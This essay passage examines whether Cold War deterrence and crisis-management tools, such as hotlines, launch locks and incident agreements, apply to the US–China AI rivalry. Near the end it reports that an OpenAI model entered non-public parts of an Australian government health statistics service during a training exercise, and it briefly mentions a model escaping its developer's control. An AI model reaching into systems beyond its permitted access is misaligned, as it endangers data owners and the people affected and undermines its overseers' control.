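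Fearon's case rests on how many things would have to go right. Suppose an attacker had a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of the 1,000 warheads, and each attempt was independent. The chance of destroying all of them would be about 37 percent (0.999^1,000). He adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack, so even a very capable AI could not confidently estimate its chance of success.

The defender can also respond. If AI made the oceans transparent, Fearon notes, China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai and the United States could keep them in Lake Superior, out of reach of the forces that hunt them. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo that no missile shield can stop, apparently in part because it feared American missile defenses. Decoys also make an attack harder, and AI can help with them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military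 Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist, a specialist on AI and nuclear war, who argues that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" and improve deception more than detection.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) takes the opposite view. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that if only one state had superintelligence, it might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon's argument seems stronger, because the defender needs to save only a few weapons while the attacker has to find nearly all of them. The argument is weakest before the defender has adapted. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces as they are now deployed, and that rushing to restore those forces would be costly and dangerous.

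Leaders' beliefs also matter. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns in the same collection that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought its rival was about to neutralize its deterrent. Karl Mueller of RAND likewise argues that expectations about AI matter more for stability than the date it arrives. A government could therefore start a war over a capability that Fearon is right to think impossible.

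A secure nuclear arsenal can protect the loser of an AI race from invasion, but it does little to stop the race. Fearon writes that before nuclear weapons, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers, it is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, so the result depends heavily on which side cares more. China would accept enormous risks to avoid conquest, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war to stop an American company from starting a large training run.

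### Tariffs and magnets

The economic deterrence that Allison described at Davos is another candidate. He had told Wilson in the summer of 2025 that the supply-chain conflict might produce an "analogue" of mutual deterrence, in which each country has to consider the other's retaliation before it acts. China had answered American tariffs with its own, which eventually reached 125 percent. It had also nearly stopped exporting rare earth magnets, and it makes more than 90 percent of those that American production lines depend on. According to Allison, the Trump administration immediately heard from Ford's chief executive, Tesla, and the makers of the F-35 fighter and the Patriot missile.

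He was more definite at Davos, where Xu reported him saying that this deterrence already had a stabilizing effect. He did not call it desirable, because the stability comes from each side threatening to do "something pretty horrible" to the other.

This claim is about trade. Allison did not say that tariffs or magnets would restrain either country's AI program, although American controls on advanced chips were part of the same dispute. The comparison with second-strike forces works in some respects, because American tariffs did not remove China's ability to withhold magnets, and China had shown it was willing to do so by doing it once.

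The harm, however, is much smaller and easier to repair. A car factory that closes for lack of magnets can reopen, and the United States can reduce its exposure by building its own magnet plants. A government that expected AI to bring lasting supremacy would probably accept temporary harm to its carmakers. Economic retaliation looks better suited to lesser offenses, such as breaking a limited agreement on AI, where the gain from cheating is also modest.

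### If the winner takes everything

*The Nuclear Fallacy*, a January 2026 essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the idea of AI deterrence. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that advanced AI is unsafe but fear a rival's victory more. Because everyone shares the risk of catastrophe but only the winner gets the prize, each government has a reason to launch an unfinished system before the other does. The essay argues that building more chips and bigger models only brings the catastrophe closer.

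How far this holds depends on how bad it is to come second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival is racing and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. Joining the race raises that to 30 percent but gives a government an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If losing is worth 0, winning 100 and catastrophe −X, then staying out is worth −0.2X and joining is worth 35 − 0.3X, so joining is better only if X is below 350. If winning is worth only 50 more than losing, the threshold falls to 175. A government therefore has more reason for restraint when coming second is less bad.

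Allison could reply that people had the same fears about the bomb. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945, but the Soviet Union survived and caught up. Roggeveen, also of the Lowy Institute, doubts that coming second, third or fourth in nuclear weapons mattered as much during the Cold War as it would have in the Second World War. A RAND paper on resilience similarly argues that a country that lost the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it coped better with the disruption. But Allison cannot rely too much on this history, because he has warned that a country leading in AI might use the technology to keep widening its lead. He has a better reply in Fearon's argument that even a widening lead in AI would not make it safe to invade a country that could still fire back.

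In the 2025 collection, Brundage and the political scientist Sarah Kreps also disagree about whether racing is dangerous in itself. Brundage thinks competition makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows what a rival can do, so fast progress could be safer if it were visible. Her argument assumes a moderate level of openness about new systems, but a government that expected the winner to take everything would be most tempted by secrecy. She also put full human-level AI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On his timetable, governments would have very little time to work out rules of deterrence like those of the Cold War.

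Deterrence carries over to AI only if the country that is behind keeps some means of retaliation that the leader's AI cannot remove, and both governments believe that means will survive. Nuclear arsenals probably meet this test when the threat is conquest, but nothing yet proposed meets it for the AI race itself. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, start from the same Cold War experience. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defenses against new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could get through a period in which another country was ahead. Their strategy does not rely on threatening a rival's projects.

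## Crisis management: hotlines, launch locks and human control

Two governments that deter each other can still stumble into a war neither wants. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to one during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the subject of Allison's first book.

### Thirteen days in 1962

American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles that Khrushchev was secretly installing in Cuba. Kennedy demanded their removal and sent the navy to stop further deliveries. After thirteen days, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy estimated the risk of nuclear war at between one in three and even, a figure Allison often repeats.

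Some of the most dangerous acts of the Cuban missile crisis happened without orders from Kennedy or Khrushchev. On October 27, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. The same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. American destroyer crews were dropping small charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and they didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. One crew member later said that the submarine's captain wanted to fire the torpedo until Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, calmed him down.

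Slow communications made all this worse. Khrushchev's letter of October 26, which offered a way out, took about twelve hours to reach Washington. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the Moscow–Washington hotline. It carried typed messages, though people often picture a red telephone. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American carrier planes were heading toward the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the planes were joining the war.

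The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and some captains played chicken. The agreement required crews to keep clear of the other side's ships, signal their maneuvers, and avoid mock attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, so neither navy gave up any strength by signing. It did not prevent deliberate harassment, and in 1988 two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

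### Which safeguards are worth sharing?

A few months before the crisis, Kennedy had ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Allison describes them as electronic locks that prevented anyone from using a weapon without the president's authorization. He argues that once the Soviet Union had the bomb, it was in the United States' interest for the Soviets to fit similar locks. A warhead fired by a rogue Soviet colonel would kill as many Americans as one fired on Khrushchev's orders, and a lock would not make the warhead more destructive.

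The locks could block a legitimate retaliation if a code failed to arrive. Partly for this reason, American missile submarines did not have them throughout the Cold War. Still, the lock was fairly easy to distinguish from the weapon.

This is often difficult with AI. The nearest counterparts to launch locks are methods for protecting model weights from theft, keeping a model within its instructions, and finding dangerous abilities before release. A method that makes an AI system follow orders more reliably also makes it a better product and a more useful military tool. Safer systems may also be used more widely. If a shared method halves the accident rate but the rival then runs three times as many systems, accidents rise by half.

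Better protection against theft keeps out the rival's spies as well as criminals, and those spies may be the best source of warning about a secret project.

The safest things to share are probably descriptions of past accidents and tests for abilities that neither government wants terrorists to have, such as help with biological weapons. But a detailed test can show a developer how to build the ability it measures. By November 2026 Washington and Beijing planned to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). This exchange would help a competitor more if it included details of how their best models work than if it covered only general procedures.

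### From San Francisco to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on the risks of AI. They also agreed to restore military channels that Beijing had cut in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In an article a month earlier, Kissinger and Allison had called for the two leaders to talk, but the timing alone does not show that the article had any influence.

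The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and produced no agreement. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about controls on chip exports. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, also faults Beijing for sending diplomats instead of engineers. Both accounts are American, and Chinese officials might reply that the chip controls were the most important AI issue between the two countries.

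That November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the closest thing yet to an AI version of the launch locks, but it is only a statement, and neither government can check how the other's command system works. McGuire calls it sensible but doubts it can serve as a template, because he thinks nuclear use is probably the only military field in which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

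Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments were reportedly considering a regular dialogue on AI safety. According to *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, both sides mainly hoped the summit would stabilize relations, particularly on economic issues. Xi proposed a relationship of "strategic stability", a term from nuclear strategy that he applied to the whole rivalry.

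More specific commitments on AI came in September. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept the proposal. Xi then spent three days in Washington. On September 26, China's state news agency Xinhua announced in *Urgent* (2026) an AI dialogue, with its next round in November, and a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced both as well. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

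The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, so the name does not mean that the talks cover only machines far more capable than people.

The channel was still mostly a plan two months later. Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not announced a date for that month's round of talks.

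Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of the commitment. One requires humans to take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the other bars AI from acting alone in "major" military actions. A drone that picks its own target would break the broader rule but might be allowed under the narrower one.

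If the broader version is right, the two leaders have gone well beyond the nuclear pledge of 2024, and McGuire's prediction was too pessimistic. The narrower version would require them to give up much less, because no general wants software to start a war by itself. Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but the specific military pledge comes from Bessent's account. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

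Human involvement may also be less of a safeguard than it seems. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, argues in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that keeping a "human in the loop" is necessary but not enough. A commander with little time may trust an algorithm's menu of options over his own judgment. Kennedy had several days to decide how to respond to the missiles in Cuba, and he used that time to move away from the air strike he had first favored. An official with four minutes to choose among three machine-written options would technically be in control, but could not reconsider as Kennedy did.

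### Four ways to use the channel

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026), a scholar of international security, calls the September commitments confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She says the commitments are not arms control, because they limit neither country's AI and include no means of enforcement or verification. The channel could therefore succeed as a confidence-building measure without slowing the AI race.

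Lonergan also notes that China judges AI's dangers partly by how they affect the Communist Party's security. This could make it hard for the two governments to agree on what counts as an incident. Beijing might want a warning about an American model that spreads forbidden political material, which Washington would regard as free speech. The two governments would do better to start with a short list of events that both fear, such as a model breaking into a military network.

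Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who directs Perry World House, proposed an "autonomous incidents agreement" at a Harvard study group described in the Belfer Center's *AI and Geopolitics*. Similar to the Cold War agreements on ships and aircraft, it would set rules for how autonomous military systems behave in peacetime and standard steps for calming a dangerous encounter. Like the 1972 agreement, it would regulate conduct that the other side can see, such as a drone boat coming too close, which a navy can notice without inspecting the boat's software.

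Programmers could build such rules into the machines, which might then follow them more consistently than the captains of the 1960s did. But a programming error could make every boat in a fleet malfunction in the same way, which a rival might mistake for a coordinated attack. Horowitz's agreement would not cover a commercial model that escapes its developer's control, so it would complement the incident channel but could not replace it.

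The R Street Institute advises Washington to talk with China but sign nothing, because an agreement that nobody can verify restrains only the party that honors it. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and began building freely, while the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. R Street's model for the talks is the Cold War hotline, which it values for keeping adversaries in contact during crises. But the United States and the Soviet Union created that hotline by signing an agreement. R Street's argument applies to limits on AI development and gives no reason to avoid a signed agreement on who would answer a hotline.

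McGuire also wants a dialogue confined to safety, but he would combine it with "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls. He put China eight months behind the United States in AI and thinks better controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He reasons that if China fell further behind, it would have more to fear from American AI and so more reason to accept limits and keep to them.

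Allison bases this partly on the Cuban missile crisis. He writes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons before it, but signed the hotline agreement and the test ban within about nine months afterward. "Nothing" is too strong, because both superpowers had signed the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions there. But the crisis did make agreement on more important matters much easier, and Chinese leaders have had no comparable fright.

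American policy in the autumn of 2026 resembled McGuire's advice. The dialogue left out export controls, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centers. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips were still a major dispute when the leaders met. Beijing did not quit the talks, so pressure and negotiation can evidently coexist for a while.

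McGuire's plan is also the riskiest of the four. Allison has warned that a country afraid of permanent disadvantage might attack first, and McGuire would deliberately increase that fear. A frightened government may be more willing to negotiate, but it is also more likely to mistake an accident for the start of an attack, which is the error a hotline is meant to prevent.

### If the incident lasts minutes

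A hotline helps only if leaders have time to use it. An AI system that attacks a power grid could do its damage before an official in Washington reached the right person in Beijing. Perry World House (2026) considers worries about the pace of AI overstated, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. This is a good reply to the claim that AI will advance too fast for any agreement to keep up, but it doesn't address attacks that end before officials learn of them.

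For the fastest incidents, governments need rules and barriers already in place. Kimball suggests automated "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead toward nuclear escalation. A message sent after the damage can still prevent retaliation if the other side reads it. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology argue for regular contact between Washington and Beijing in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

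The recipient must also believe the message, which is difficult when nobody can be sure who caused an incident. Suppose Beijing thinks a cyberattack is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate, and Washington says it was an accident. Beijing learns nothing if a guilty government would always say the same, but if a guilty government would say so only one time in five, Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident should rise from 50 to about 83 percent. Washington can make its message more credible by including technical logs that are hard to fake, or by sending it before Beijing has noticed any damage.

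A company will often be the first to know about an AI incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would have seen American computers breaking into a government system, and the White House might not have known why. A channel between governments therefore works only if companies report incidents quickly to their own government. With open-weight models, there may be no company to make that report, because a criminal who runs a downloaded copy does not report to its developer.

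The same exposure to private firms has one advantage. Perry World House points out that companies' testing practices and standards are already partly public, so governments can cite them in an agreement without revealing military secrets. This helps more with preventing incidents than with explaining one that has just happened.

### Luck

Dean Acheson, who advised Kennedy during the missile crisis, later credited its outcome to "plain dumb luck". Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, also came to think that luck had prevented a nuclear war. If they were right, diplomats who apply Cold War methods to AI may be copying people who succeeded by luck.

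The survival of both countries is weak evidence against this. Kennedy put the chance of avoiding war in 1962 at between a half and two thirds, so a peaceful outcome was possible even with mediocre leadership. The longer record does not settle the matter either. The chance of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war is about 45 percent if the annual risk is 1 percent, and about 92 percent if it is 0.1 percent, so that record favors the lower figure by only about two to one.

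Allison credits "grace and good fortune" as well as statecraft, and there is evidence of skill in how Kennedy handled the crisis. Most of his military advisers wanted to bomb Cuba and then invade, not knowing that Soviet troops there already had short-range nuclear weapons. Kennedy chose a blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. But his restraint would not have helped if the submarine's captain had fired.

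The objection that luck prevented nuclear war weakens general claims about the Cold War more than it weakens the case for particular tools. The absence of nuclear war does not prove that American and Soviet statesmen knew how to manage nuclear weapons. It is much easier to see how the message about the *Liberty* removed a specific reason for alarm, or how a rule against mock attacks made a shooting at sea less likely. And if the 1962 crisis ended without war largely because of luck, Washington and Beijing have all the more reason to agree on what counts as an AI incident before a serious one occurs.
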